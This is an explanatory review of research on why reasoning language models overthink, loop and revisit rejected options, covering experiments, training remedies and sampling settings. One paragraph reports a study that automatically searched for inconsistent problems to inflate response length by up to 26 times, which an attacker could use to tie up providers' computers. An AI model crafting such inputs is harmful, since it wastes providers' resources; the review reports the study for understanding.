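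To measure the guess, they closed the reasoning before it began and made the model answer immediately, 64 times per question. For numerical answers, they calculated the average distance between these guesses and the model's final answer after full reasoning. For multiple-choice questions, they calculated the share of guesses that differed from the final answer. They tested DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter distilled model on letter counting, logic puzzles and the AIME.

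In each case they split the questions into a low-conflict half and a high-conflict half. In their main results, traces in the high-conflict half were between 21% and 43% longer. DeepSeek-R1's traces on the logic puzzles, for example, averaged 4,214 tokens in the high-conflict half and 2,966 in the low-conflict half.

Harder questions could produce both worse guesses and longer traces. Dang and colleagues respond that the number of tokens before the first answer was almost the same in all groups within a task, so the difference in length came after that answer. This is good evidence for the letter-counting and logic tasks. The AIME result is harder to interpret because almost all the guesses were wrong, and a guess of about 20 is further from the final answer when that answer is large.

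Two experiments on the distilled model test the cause more directly. In one, a program deleted the question from the model's input as soon as the trace contained an answer. The model then continued and could still read its earlier reasoning.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, question kept | Accuracy, question deleted | Cut in tokens after the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter counting (English) | 93.8% | 93.2% | 31.1% |
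| Letter counting (Chinese) | 73.4% | 72.9% | 35.8% |
| Logic puzzles | 27.2% | 29.3% | 33.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 66.7% | 53.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 36.7% | 46.7% | 34.3% |

Accuracy hardly fell, and on the harder tasks it rose, mostly because traces that would otherwise have ended in a loop now reached an answer. (On the AIME the gains amount to one problem and three problems.)

Deleting the question also makes all checking harder, including useful checks unrelated to a first guess. That alone should have shortened high-conflict and low-conflict traces by similar proportions, but the gap between them narrowed from 31.5% to 15.2% on letter counting and from 43.1% to 12.5% on AIME 2024. This suggests that the guess itself also affects trace length.

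In the other experiment, they changed the guess by training the model on short statements about particular letter counts, some true and some false, and then tested it on the same words. False statements lengthened the traces on low-conflict questions from 355.5 to 454.9 tokens, and true statements shortened them on high-conflict questions from 600.8 to 412.1. Both comparisons used a baseline model trained on statements about other words, so the extra training itself can't explain the difference. This is the strongest causal evidence for any of the explanations in this section, though it comes from one model doing one very simple task.

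Dang and colleagues also looked at attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes when the model computes the next one. Attention to the question was low for most of the trace but rose to more than four times its usual level when the model was about to write a word such as "Wait". They think this makes the guess influence the reasoning again. But attention would also rise if the model were simply checking its result against the question, so the pattern adds little to the two experiments.

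### What the surplus consists of

Researchers at the University of Michigan and Google DeepMind built a tool called TRACE to find out what a model does with the extra tokens when it keeps thinking. They first described it in *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*. The published version is *Towards Structural Understanding of LLM Overthinking* (Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues, 2026).

TRACE uses a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to split a trace into sub-thoughts. A sub-thought is a self-contained, complete piece of text that reaches an answer. Gemini then labels how each sub-thought relates to what came before. A sub-thought may verify the previous answer, correct it, return to an earlier path, branch out to a new method, or go off topic.

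TRACE then turns the trace into a graph. Each distinct answer becomes a point, and each move from one sub-thought to the next becomes an arrow, so when a sub-thought confirms the previous answer, the arrow loops back to the same point. Finally, TRACE overlays the graphs for similar questions and discards the points and arrows that appear in only a few of them.

The remaining two patterns, Explorer and Late Landing, occur in traces with at least three answers. In Explorer, the model moves among several answers, any of which may be right. On the train problem, it might go from 11:05 to 10:55 to 11:25 and back to 11:05. In Late Landing, early answers are mostly wrong, and the right one comes near the end and is then repeatedly confirmed, as in 10:45, 10:55, 11:05, 11:05, 11:05. Qwen3-235B, the largest model tested, showed the Explorer pattern. Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-30B and a 70-billion-parameter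 distilled model showed Late Landing.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that excessive verification and exploration are the main drivers of overthinking, but their graphs show only that these make up most of the surplus tokens, not why the model writes them. Nearly all the labels available for a later sub-thought are kinds of checking or exploring, so a long trace was bound to consist mostly of them.

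Zhang and colleagues define overthinking as whatever follows the point where another sub-thought adds less than a chosen threshold. On a set of date-arithmetic questions, they put that point at the eighth sub-thought. Forcing Qwen3-235B to answer there gave 63.3% accuracy, compared with 52.9% for its full traces. For Qwen3-32B the figures were 84.8% and 83.8%. They chose the point from results on the same questions, so the gains are probably overstated. They also ran the models at temperature zero with a token limit, and forcing an answer would produce one from any trace that was heading into a loop.

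Some of the repeated verification was also useful, because Qwen3-32B fairly often reached a better answer after confirming one twice. Stopping it after two confirmations in a row reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 68.9%. Stopping after three gave 80.2%, with about 40% fewer words than the full traces.

The same study compares thinking with immediate answers. On the easiest grade-school problems, thinking raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 97.4% to 100% but lengthened its responses from 47 words to 320. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 74.8% to 91.5%, and responses became nearly nine times as long. On the hardest date questions, accuracy rose from 8.7% to 45.4%. Making the model think less on every question would therefore shorten its responses to the easiest problems with little loss of accuracy, but it would do the most damage on the hardest date questions.

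### Questions that have no answer

If doubt prolongs a trace, questions with a missing or contradictory premise should produce the longest ones. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, took GSM8K questions, deleted one number needed for the solution, and had people check that the questions could no longer be solved. The best response briefly points out the missing number. The researchers recorded how many tokens each model wrote and how often it declined to answer or asked for the missing information.

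| Model | Tokens, complete question | Tokens, premise missing | Declined or asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| OpenAI o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which have no separate reasoning stage, wrote no more than usual. The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much as usual, and most of them were less likely to decline to answer. When asked only "What is the value of *a*?", DeepSeek-R1 wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

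Fan and colleagues found that reasoning models often identified the missing premise early, but then used the extra tokens to return to the question, guess at what the user might have meant, and express doubt about their own conclusion. They also found that distillation spreads this behaviour from a teacher model's responses to the student.

Training may explain part of this. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, every problem has an answer, so a model never earns a reward by declining. Hu and colleagues cite two studies in which such training made models less willing to decline even unanswerable questions. But o1, a reasoning model, declined more often than any other model in the table. It still wrote more than twice as much as usual, so training can evidently teach a model to decline without teaching it to do so quickly.

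All these models date from 2025 or earlier. *Inducing Overthink*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, describes a more recent experiment from Zhejiang University and Alibaba. Wang, Cao and colleagues searched automatically for logically inconsistent versions of problems that produce long responses. They tested DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Thinking, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Responses grew by up to 26.1 times on the MATH benchmark, far more than with hand-made questions that lacked a premise. The inputs were selected for length, so this is a maximum, and ordinary mistakes in a user's question will have a much smaller effect. The result matters mainly for providers, because an attacker could use such inputs to tie up their computers.

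### Putting a price on length

The most direct remedy is to set *λ* above zero, so that the reward is correctness minus a fixed penalty for each token. However, this can train a model to underthink on the problems that need the most thought. In the model of Zhai and colleagues, a solver that can track its progress needs *K*/*p* steps on average, for an average penalty of *λK*/*p*. Finishing is worthwhile only if this penalty is less than the reward of 1, which means *K* < *p*/*λ*. With *p* = 0.5 and *λ* = 0.01, the best policy solves every problem that needs fewer than 50 advances and gives up immediately on any that need more.

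A reward that depends on difficulty should avoid this. Zhai and colleagues suggest a token budget that grows with the problem's difficulty. It would have to grow considerably, since they found that Qwen3 needed an average of 1 step to reach a correct answer on the easiest MATH-500 problems and 30.5 on the hardest. During training, difficulty is easy to estimate from the share of correct responses in each group. After training, the model has to judge difficulty itself, and Hu and colleagues report that models do this imperfectly. The models' reasoning gets longer as problems become more complex, but beyond a certain point it gets shorter again, even with plenty of tokens left.

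Huang and colleagues compared several of these methods on the same 7-billion-parameter distilled model. Efficient Reasoning penalizes length, LC-R1 rewards compressed traces, and AdaptThink trains the model to skip thinking where it can. GRPO-LEAD combines a length-dependent reward with extra weight on hard problems. The last two rows are plain GRPO and SAGE-GRPO, Huang and colleagues' own method.

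| Training | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 91.6% | 3,871 | 37.1% | 12,540 |
| Efficient Reasoning | 89.8% | 2,408 | 36.2% | 7,501 |
| LC-R1 | 87.3% | 2,076 | 35.7% | 7,458 |
| AdaptThink | 88.9% | 2,199 | 35.0% | 7,807 |
| GRPO-LEAD | 89.5% | 2,752 | 36.1% | 7,842 |
| GRPO | 92.0% | 3,219 | 38.4% | 10,123 |
| SAGE-GRPO | 93.0% | 2,141 | 38.0% | 6,583 |

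With the four length-saving rewards, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 2.1 points on AIME 2025 and by 1.8 to 4.3 points on the easier MATH-500, while on AIME 2024 it stayed level or rose slightly. If the rewards caused underthinking mainly on hard problems, the AIME losses should have been the largest. The AIME has too few problems to settle the matter, but these results show no sign of the collapse that a flat length penalty could cause in theory. The difficulty weighting in GRPO-LEAD didn't clearly help on AIME 2025, where it did about as well as the flat penalty.

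Training could also reward only the steps that make progress. *Know When to Stop* (2026) proposes a similar scheme that assigns credit to segments of a trace, and argues that length alone doesn't show what a model is doing wrong. It uses simple text patterns to detect behaviours such as circular rephrasing, unresolved contradictions and confirmatory checks. The most informative of its signals was more than four times as common in wrong traces as in right ones. Such a signal could still be a symptom of a hard problem. Rewarding progress also requires a way to recognise it.

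### Learning from shorter traces

Developers can also change the training examples instead of the reward. Chen and colleagues cut responses down to the first correct solution plus one reflection, and trained the model to imitate them. Dang and colleagues tried this on their distilled model. On letter counting, it halved the length of the traces and raised accuracy from 73.4% to 78.9%. On AIME 2024, it lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 50.0%, a loss of four problems out of 30. This is the clearest sign of underthinking among the training remedies, since the model evidently needed much of the removed reasoning on hard problems.

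The same training shortened the traces, but the first guess kept much of its influence on their length. On letter counting, high-conflict traces, where the model's first guess disagreed with its working, were 31.5% longer than low-conflict ones before training and 26.7% longer after it. A variant that trained the model to prefer short responses over long ones widened the gap to 46.3%.

SAGE-RL, the method of Huang and colleagues, takes its short examples from the model itself. It collects eight responses to each training problem, six from ordinary sampling and two from a step-by-step version of their search for the traces to which the model assigns the highest probability. The reward is unchanged. The searched traces tend to be shorter and more often correct, so ordinary GRPO (or GSPO) makes that style of reasoning more probable. After training, the model no longer needs the search.

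According to The Decoder, models trained this way used 44.1% fewer tokens on average and scored 2.1% higher. Part of the accuracy gain comes from the extra training rather than the search. In the table, plain GRPO does slightly better than SAGE-GRPO on AIME 2025, but it needs 54% more tokens. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on AIME 2025 rose by 6.2 points with SAGE and GSPO, and by 4.2 points with GSPO alone. The search adds little to training time, which rose from 27.1 to 30.2 hours for this model.

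The training seems to do little harm to performance on hard problems. It doesn't penalize length, so the model gains nothing by giving up, and a short wrong trace earns no reward, however probable the model rates it. For Qwen3-8B, the strongest model tested, the main gain was shorter responses. The Decoder reports that its responses on AIME 2025 fell from 18,342 to 9,183 tokens with no loss of accuracy, but Huang and colleagues' results show a small drop, from 67.3% to 66.0%. GSPO without the search produced almost the same drop.

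SAGE-RL is also a counterexample to Zhai and colleagues' claim that any fix must make the reward depend on length. Its reward ignores length, yet the traces became nearly half as long. A reward that doesn't penalize extra tokens gives the model no incentive to stop, but training can still teach it to stop sooner if the training examples include short, correct traces.

### Effort settings

Providers of commercial models often leave the choice to the customer through an effort setting, such as low, medium or high. This resembles letting the user choose *λ*. Aggarwal and Welleck built an open version called L1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to keep to a length given in the prompt. Commercial providers publish little about how they train models to follow these settings, so outsiders can't say what reward was used for the models of 2026.

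In the coding-agent study by Cuadron and colleagues, o1 resolved fewer issues at low effort than at high effort, so at low effort it failed some issues that it could have resolved at high effort. The effort setting also applies to every request, so a user who chooses low effort to save money on easy questions gets less thinking on hard ones too.

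## Why do models get stuck repeating themselves?

Unlike a trace that merely contains surplus reasoning, a trace caught in a verbatim loop usually runs to the token limit without reaching an answer. Pipis and colleagues point to imperfect learning as a key cause. When a model hasn't learned which step comes next, it spreads its probability over several candidates, and an easy step backwards, such as restating the problem, can become the most likely continuation. Each repetition then tends to make the next one more likely. A higher temperature breaks up most of these loops, but it doesn't teach the model the step it failed to learn, so the traces stay longer than necessary.

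### Loop rates on competition problems

Pipis and colleagues ran nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens, and counted a response as looping if it repeated a sequence of 30 tokens at least 20 times. Under a looser rule of ten tokens repeated ten times, QwQ-32B's looping rate at temperature zero rises from 4% to 49%. But when the researchers read responses that only the looser rule had flagged, nearly all were false alarms, such as a solution that kept reusing one algebraic expression.

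Every model looped at temperature zero. Among the Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the rate was 76% at 1.5 billion parameters, 49% at 7 billion and 37% at 32 billion. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a student of QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for its teacher. The paper's central argument is that the student's extra looping must come from errors in what it learned, since a perfect copy of the teacher would loop equally often.

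Harder problems also produced more loops. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped 51% of the time on the 20 problems it found hardest, compared with 13% on the 20 easiest. Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easy problems. They often presented the answer they had found and then repeated a sentence like "We'll produce answer in plain text" without end, which happened more on easy problems because they solved more of those.

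### When going back is the most likely step

Suppose a teacher model has just written "9:40 plus 85 minutes is". With probability 0.7 it continues with the right time, and with probability 0.3 it goes back and rereads the question. A student that can't do this kind of sum learns from many such traces that a time comes next, but not which time, so it splits the 0.7 evenly among, say, five plausible times, giving each 0.14. The words for rereading the question hardly depend on the sum, so the student learns them easily and gives them the full 0.3. Greedy decoding picks the most likely option, so the student rereads the question. It then reaches the same point with much the same probabilities and rereads the question again.

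Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion, and they prove the general case. Imagine *n* equally common kinds of context, each with its own correct step. The teacher takes the correct step with probability 1 − *p* and an easy step with probability *p*. The student can't tell the contexts apart, so it has to use the same probabilities in all of them: *q*₀ for the easy step and *q*₁ to *q*ₙ for the hard ones. Training minimises the average loss

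$$\ell = -p\log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

Whatever probability remains for the hard steps, the sum of their logarithms is largest when they share it equally, so each gets (1 − *q*₀)/*n*. Putting that into the loss and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{p}{q_0} = \frac{1-p}{1-q_0}$$

which means *q*₀ = *p*, and each hard step gets (1 − *p*)/*n*. Greedy decoding goes back whenever *p* is larger than (1 − *p*)/*n*. With *p* = 0.3, three indistinguishable options are already enough. If the teacher went back only one time in ten, it would take ten.

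The student in this argument correctly learns how often the teacher goes back, but it loops because it is unsure about everything else. This may also explain why reasoning models loop more than ordinary ones, because their training traces are full of restating and backtracking, which makes *p* large. The ordinary instruction-following versions of Phi-4 and one of the Qwen models hardly looped in the same tests. Reinforcement learning doesn't obviously help. Phi-4-reasoning looped in 43% of its responses, and a version with some added reinforcement learning looped in 45%.

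### A task small enough to count the options

In a real trace nobody can list all the possible next steps, so Pipis and colleagues built a task where they could, extending a puzzle by Bachmann and Nagarajan. The model reads a shuffled list of connections that form a star, with five paths leading from a root to different endpoints. It is also given one endpoint as the goal, and has to write a walk from a start node, through the root, to that goal. The labels change with every example, so the model can't memorise a route. Only the choice at the root is hard, because everywhere else there is a single way forward.

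The training walks imitate a chain of thought that sometimes starts over. At each node they move towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3. A perfect learner with greedy decoding would go straight to the goal. A learner that can't choose between the five paths should give each of them a probability of 0.14. Returning to the start is then the most likely step at 0.3, so greedy decoding should pick it and repeat the cycle.

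That prediction assumes a learner that considers only its current position. A language model has the whole walk in its input, so it could in principle change course after going back and forth. To test this, Pipis and colleagues trained a small language model with 85 million parameters from scratch. With paths of four steps, the model still looped, and many walks just alternated between the start and the root. Greedy decoding reached the goal in 5.5% of tests, well below the 20% expected from choosing a path at random. With paths of two steps, where the choice at the root is easier to learn, the same kind of model hardly looped and reached the goal almost every time.

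Shrinking the model made it loop again, even on the short paths. At temperature zero, the full 12-layer model never returned from the root to the start, while a two-layer version did so about 10 times per walk and a one-layer version about 53 times. The smaller models also made the jump back more likely than it was in the training data. Its probability averaged 0.47 and 0.75 respectively in their own walks, compared with 0.3 in the data. The proof keeps the probability of the easy step at exactly *p*, so it understates how strongly a weak model prefers that step.

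Because of a bug, the program used in the first version of these experiments didn't mark which tokens were padding. Pipis and colleagues retrained the affected models and report that their main conclusions still hold.

### Making the same mistake again

In some loops, the model advances through the problem but makes the same error every time. In one AIME problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B had to count the arrangements of the digits 1 to 8 that are divisible by 22. It correctly worked out that the digits in the odd positions must add up to 18, and so must those in the even positions. Then it left out the last digit and required the other three digits in even positions to add up to 18. This would force the last digit to be 0, which isn't available. The model identifies the contradiction, restarts the analysis, leaves out the last digit again, and reaches the same contradiction. It does this five more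 times.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a second version of the star task, in which nothing is hard to learn. The training walks choose one of the five paths at random, follow it to the end, and return to the start if it was the wrong one. The trained model's probabilities were within around 0.05 of the correct 0.2 for each path, but the path it rated slightly more likely on one visit to the start was usually the one it rated more likely on the next. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely option, so even a slight difference made the model repeat the same path. It took its favoured path nearly 12 times per walk on average and reached the goal in only 44% of tests.

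The model's preferences come at least partly from what it learned, not only from copying its earlier choice. On consecutive visits, the top-ranked option was the same 80% of the time, and the second-ranked option was the same 60% of the time. Greedy decoding never takes the second-ranked option, so the model had no earlier choice of it to copy.

Changing the training walks removed these loops. The new walks lower the probability of a path already tried by 0.1 and give that probability to the untried paths. After one failed attempt, the tried path has probability 0.1 and each of the others has 0.225, a gap larger than the model's typical error. With greedy decoding, the retrained model never repeated a path and always reached the goal. The idea is promising for distillation, since a developer could choose teacher traces that try something new after a failure. It would be harder to apply to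 real text, where someone would have to decide whether two differently worded attempts are the same.

The two mechanisms can also combine. Pipis and colleagues tried a star with ten paths, where the teacher takes the right path half the time and each of four wrong paths with probability 0.125. A student that can't recognise the right path can still recognise the one it has just tried, because it appears in the walk so far. The best the student can do is give that path a probability of 0.125 and split the remaining 0.875 evenly among the other nine, at about 0.097 each, which makes the path that just failed the most likely choice. Greedy accuracy was 15%, although a perfect learner would have gone straight to the goal.

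### Why a loop is hard to leave

In both AIME traces that Pipis and colleagues study closely, the model's probability for its top choice climbs towards 1 once the final loop begins. They found that a very small amount of repetitive training text can produce this effect. When one in a thousand training walks only alternated between start and root, the probability of jumping back rose towards 1 as a loop went on. Without those walks, it stayed flat or drifted down.

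The arithmetic shows why so little is enough. An ordinary walk moves from start to root with probability 0.7 and then jumps back with probability 0.3, so it makes the round trip with probability 0.21. A looping walk always makes it. After *k* round trips in a row, the odds that the text is one of the looping examples are

$$\frac{0.001}{0.999} \times \frac{1}{0.21^{k}}$$

The odds are about one to two (roughly a one in three chance) after four trips around the loop and more than two to one after five, so a good predictor should then expect the loop to continue. Real models probably learn this from ordinary training text, which also contains passages that repeat many times.

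*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026) describes the result as a lock. If *e*ₖ is the chance of leaving after the *k*-th repetition, the chance of still being in the loop after *m* repetitions is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{m}(1-e_k)$$

If a model has a constant 10% chance of leaving a loop at each repetition, 12% of loops last beyond 20 repetitions. If the chance starts at 10% but halves with each repetition, about 81% of loops never end.

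Duan and colleagues found that most of the model's attention, the weight it gives to earlier tokens, went to the very first tokens of the text and to the most recent 128. Once those recent tokens are all repetitions, the model relies mainly on repetitions to choose the next token. The hidden states at corresponding points of successive cycles also became almost identical. This could plausibly explain why loops persist, but they observed the attention without changing it, so they can't say how much it contributes to keeping the model in a loop.

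A better model can sometimes get out of a loop. Pipis and colleagues cut OpenThinker3-1.5B's traces at three points and had its teacher, QwQ-32B, continue from each one. They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and asked GPT-5 which made real progress.

| Where they cut the student's trace | Teacher, greedy decoding | Teacher, sampled | Student, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
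| Pairing letters, start of the final loop | escapes | 34 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Divisibility by 22, first contradiction | escapes | 50 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| Divisibility by 22, inside the final loop | loops | 34 of 50 | 10 of 50 |

The teacher corrected the mistake immediately in all five greedy continuations from the first contradiction in the divisibility problem. But it looped in all five that started later, when the student was already repeating the same two sums. The student's confused text may have caused this, or the teacher may have its own weakness at that step; two problems are too few to tell which. The difference suggests that switching to a stronger model, or intervening in any other way, will work better before the text starts to repeat.

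### Number loops and statement loops

Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks meant to provoke loops, with 100 tasks of each of seven kinds. Three kinds are square roots, long division and Newton's method, all calculated to hundreds of decimal places. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, truth-teller puzzles, path planning and logical paradoxes. The instructions require the model to write out every step.

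The models got stuck in number loops, which repeat a group of digits, and statement loops, which repeat whole sentences. In one published example of a number loop, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B was asked for 1 ÷ 193 to 250 places. It correctly worked out that the digits repeat every 192 places, but while copying them out it fell into a wrong cycle of about 25 digits. Shortly before statement loops, while the wording still varied, reflective words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent. Duan and colleagues interpret this as an impasse, in which the model can't find a solution but keeps trying. That fits the account of Pipis and colleagues, since "Wait, let me re-read the problem" is an easy backward step that stays available when no forward step is likely.

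Duan and colleagues found that turning thinking on made statement loops more common in all six commercial services they tested. The rate was mostly very low either way. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, it was 0.3% with thinking and zero without.

Some of the impasses come from the tasks themselves. GPT-5 wrote the problems, and Duan and colleagues list filters for precision and depth of reasoning, but none for whether a solution exists. One path-planning task requires a route through a four-dimensional grid from (0,0,0,0) to (9,9,9,9). Each move changes one coordinate by 1, and between the start and end the route must avoid every point whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3. Since each move changes the sum by 1, every route has to pass through a point with a sum of 3, so there is no solution.

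One truth-teller puzzle with twelve people has exactly two consistent answers. Qwen3-32B found both, which was the full answer, but then concluded that such a puzzle should have only one and went into a loop that begins "I'm at a loss. Both scenarios are valid."

The rule for number loops also has a gap. It flags any repeating run of digits longer than 500 tokens, on the grounds that no task needs more than 500 digits. But one published task asks for 700 decimal places of the square root of 99,980,001. The root is exactly 9,999, so all 700 decimal places are zeros, and the rule would flag a correct answer from a model that uses one token per digit. LoopBench is useful for studying loops, but its rates are a poor guide to how often users would encounter them. On the AIME, with the same settings, none of the open models looped on more than 10% of the problems.

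Loops are also common in tasks that involve lists. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* reports that, under default settings, Qwen3-4B never looped on prompts for prose but looped on 21% of prompts for structured output. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 7% and 16%. In *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026), researchers trained three models to reason and then write long reviews of stories against set criteria. Of 4,007 failed reviews, 88.6% contained semantic loops, and about 96% of the loops occurred in three criteria that involve listing things. The models came from different families but tended to loop in the same places. A list gives a model many chances to reuse the same opening words and has no natural stopping point.

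### Do larger models loop less?

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models within a family loop less, but Duan and colleagues report no significant correlation between looping and model size. Looking at the two kinds of loop separately shows that their results are closer than their conclusions. The LoopBench rates for open models in this table are for temperature 0.6.

| Model | AIME, temperature 0 | LoopBench, statement loops | LoopBench, number loops |
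|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | – | – |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 44.9% | 17.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | – | 37.1% | 19.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 36.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | – | 10.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | – | 5.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | – | 4.3% | 26.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 5.8% | 24.3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% | 13.4% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | – | 0.3% | 5.0% |
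| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | – | 0.3% | 4.4% |

Larger models in both Qwen families get stuck in statement loops less often, although at temperature 0.1 the decline stops at 14 billion parameters. Number loops become more common with size in Qwen3, so its combined rate looks flat, at about 29%, 27% and 31%. Pipis and colleagues used AIME problems, which don't ask for hundreds of digits, so they were mostly counting repeated sentences, and the two studies agree on those.

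Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the rest. An AIME problem always has a correct next step, and a larger model is more likely to have learned it. Extra capacity helps less with copying a long, nearly periodic string of digits, and it can't help a model find a route when none exists.

Training seems to matter more than size. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B have the same number of parameters, but the distilled model looped about nine times as often on the AIME and produced six times as many statement loops on LoopBench. The smaller OpenThinker3-7B looped on 10% of AIME problems, also less often than R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. But distillation doesn't always make looping worse. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1 had statement loops on 6.3% of LoopBench tasks, fewer than the ordinary Qwen3-8B.

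Two other studies give mixed evidence on whether larger models loop less. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) found that, with greedy decoding, 83% of failed AIME traces from the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled Qwen kept resuming from a point they had already ruled out, compared with 52% for the 7-billion-parameter version. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) tested four models and describes two of them, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, as prone to endless loops. It measured this on three prompts already known to cause trouble, so it shows only that models of that size can still loop.

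### Temperature and repetition penalties

Raising the temperature makes a model choose less likely steps more often. In the star task, a model that hasn't learned which path is right assigns a probability of 0.30 to going back and 0.14 to each path, so greedy decoding always goes back. Sampling at temperature 1 goes back only 30% of the time, but it still takes the right path on only about one visit in seven, because the right path is no more probable than the others.

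This drawback can be seen in the length of the walks. Pipis and colleagues trained a model on four-step walks that sometimes explore a wrong path and take the right one on half of their visits to the root. At temperature 1, the model's walks averaged 67.4 steps, 2.74 times the 24.6 steps of a perfect learner. The model reached the goal 72% of the time, while a perfect learner with the same token limit would almost always reach it. In the version where the model had only slight, persistent preferences, raising the temperature increased accuracy to about 99%, with walks as long as the teacher's. So temperature works well when the model is nearly right. On the AIME, the OpenThinker students mostly stopped looping at higher temperatures but still wrote more than their teacher.

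Number loops respond less than statement loops to changes in sampling settings. When Duan and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 and changed two other sampling limits, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's statement loops fell from 61.4% to 3.9%, while its number loops fell from 30.6% to 14.9%. For Phi-4-reasoning, statement loops fell from 33.4% to 9.0%, but number loops nearly doubled, from 19.7% to 38.9%. Number loops may have risen because more of the model's responses got far enough to start writing digits.

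The other common remedy is to penalise repetition directly. A repetition penalty lowers the score of every token that has already appeared. Duan and colleagues applied a mild one to all their open models, but the loops in the table still occurred. Qwen recommends a temperature of 1.0 and a presence penalty of 1.5 for general tasks with its 2026 model Qwen3.5-9B. The presence penalty subtracts 1.5 from the score of any token already used, which at temperature 1 cuts its odds by a factor of about 4.5. For precise coding, Qwen recommends a temperature of 0.6 and no penalty, presumably because programs have to reuse the same names.

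Reasoning has the same problem, since a proof or calculation needs to repeat its own expressions. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* tests DRY, a sampling rule that penalises a token for continuing a repeat of earlier text, with a larger penalty for a longer repeat. DRY lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks by up to 14.2 points. Basing the penalty on the number of repetitions instead of their length avoided this loss, and only 1 of 1,800 structured outputs still ran to the limit, although the models added fewer new items to their lists. Counting repetitions makes sense because it is normal for a long expression to occur three times in mathematics, which is also why Pipis and colleagues set their threshold at 20.

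### Loops in the models of 2026

Developers still treat looping as a problem. *Jais 3* (2026) describes six Arabic-centred models, from 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. Its developers gave each model a short round of training against what they call doom loops, between ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, using examples from the model's own looping responses. They evidently didn't expect size alone to solve the problem. Their description of the method doesn't include loop rates from before and after this training, so the training's benefit is unclear.

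*Speculative Probing* (2026) collected about 10,000 traces from Qwen3.5-Plus and used GPT-5.4 to label those that looped without making progress. It then drew a balanced set of roughly 5,000 from the shorter traces. If half of those were positive, GPT-5.4 must have flagged at least a quarter of the original traces. That would be a very high rate for verbatim loops, so the label probably covers much rumination and semantic looping too. The label is also hard to reproduce, since GPT-5.4-mini matched it only about as often as chance (51.5%) when given the same task.

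User reports are less reliable, but they show what looping looks like in an agent. In the Nvidia developer forum thread *Qwen/Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (and FP8) has landed*, one user describes the model calling the same tool with the same parameters dozens of times. A repetition penalty of 1.1 and a temperature of 0.4 seemed to help at first, but the repetition came back after about 30,000 tokens.

Pipis and colleagues suggest making the teacher's traces easier to learn from. A developer could find the steps that the student can't predict, where its loss is high, and add a brief hint there. In terms of their proof, a good hint reduces *n*, the number of steps that the student can't tell apart. With *p* = 0.3, reducing *n* to two would be enough to make greedy decoding move forward. They haven't yet tested this method on a real reasoning model.

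## What does returning to a rejected move reveal?

A reasoning model can return to an option it has already rejected without falling into a loop. It may analyse a chess move, find that it loses a piece, look at two other moves, and then analyse the first one again as if nothing had been settled. Some models then play the rejected move. The model may not be using its earlier verdict, it may be unsure of that verdict, or its choice may not depend on the written analysis. There is some evidence for each explanation. In one board game, models' choices mostly did not depend on the deeper part of their analysis, where refutations are found. But human players and chess programs also return to rejected moves, often for good reason, so returning to one isn't a fault in itself.

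### A rule against going back

*D-Skill* (Yuan, Li and Gonzalez, 2026) improved a weaker model without retraining it. A stronger model, the teacher, and the weaker model, the student, attempted the same tasks. A third model then read both records and wrote a "skill document" of lessons in ordinary English, which the student reads before each new task. One experiment used chess puzzles from the website Lichess, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the teacher, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the student, and Claude Sonnet 5 writing the lessons. The student could use simple tools, for example to list undefended pieces or show the board after a given line of play.

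The first pitfall the document lists is restating the analysis of a move when no tool has returned anything new. The second is continuing manual analysis after a tool has settled the matter, and if the same sentence appears twice, the student must stop mid-thought and act. The third is playing a move that the student's own analysis has found to be bad. Once the analysis contains a concrete refutation, the move is ruled out, and the student must not re-examine it "hoping for a different conclusion", though it may rerun a tool on the exact line that refuted the move.

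The same student got a similar rule for ALFWorld, a text game in which it fetches and moves household objects. It must not return to surfaces it has already searched and found empty. So the habit of going back probably isn't specific to chess.

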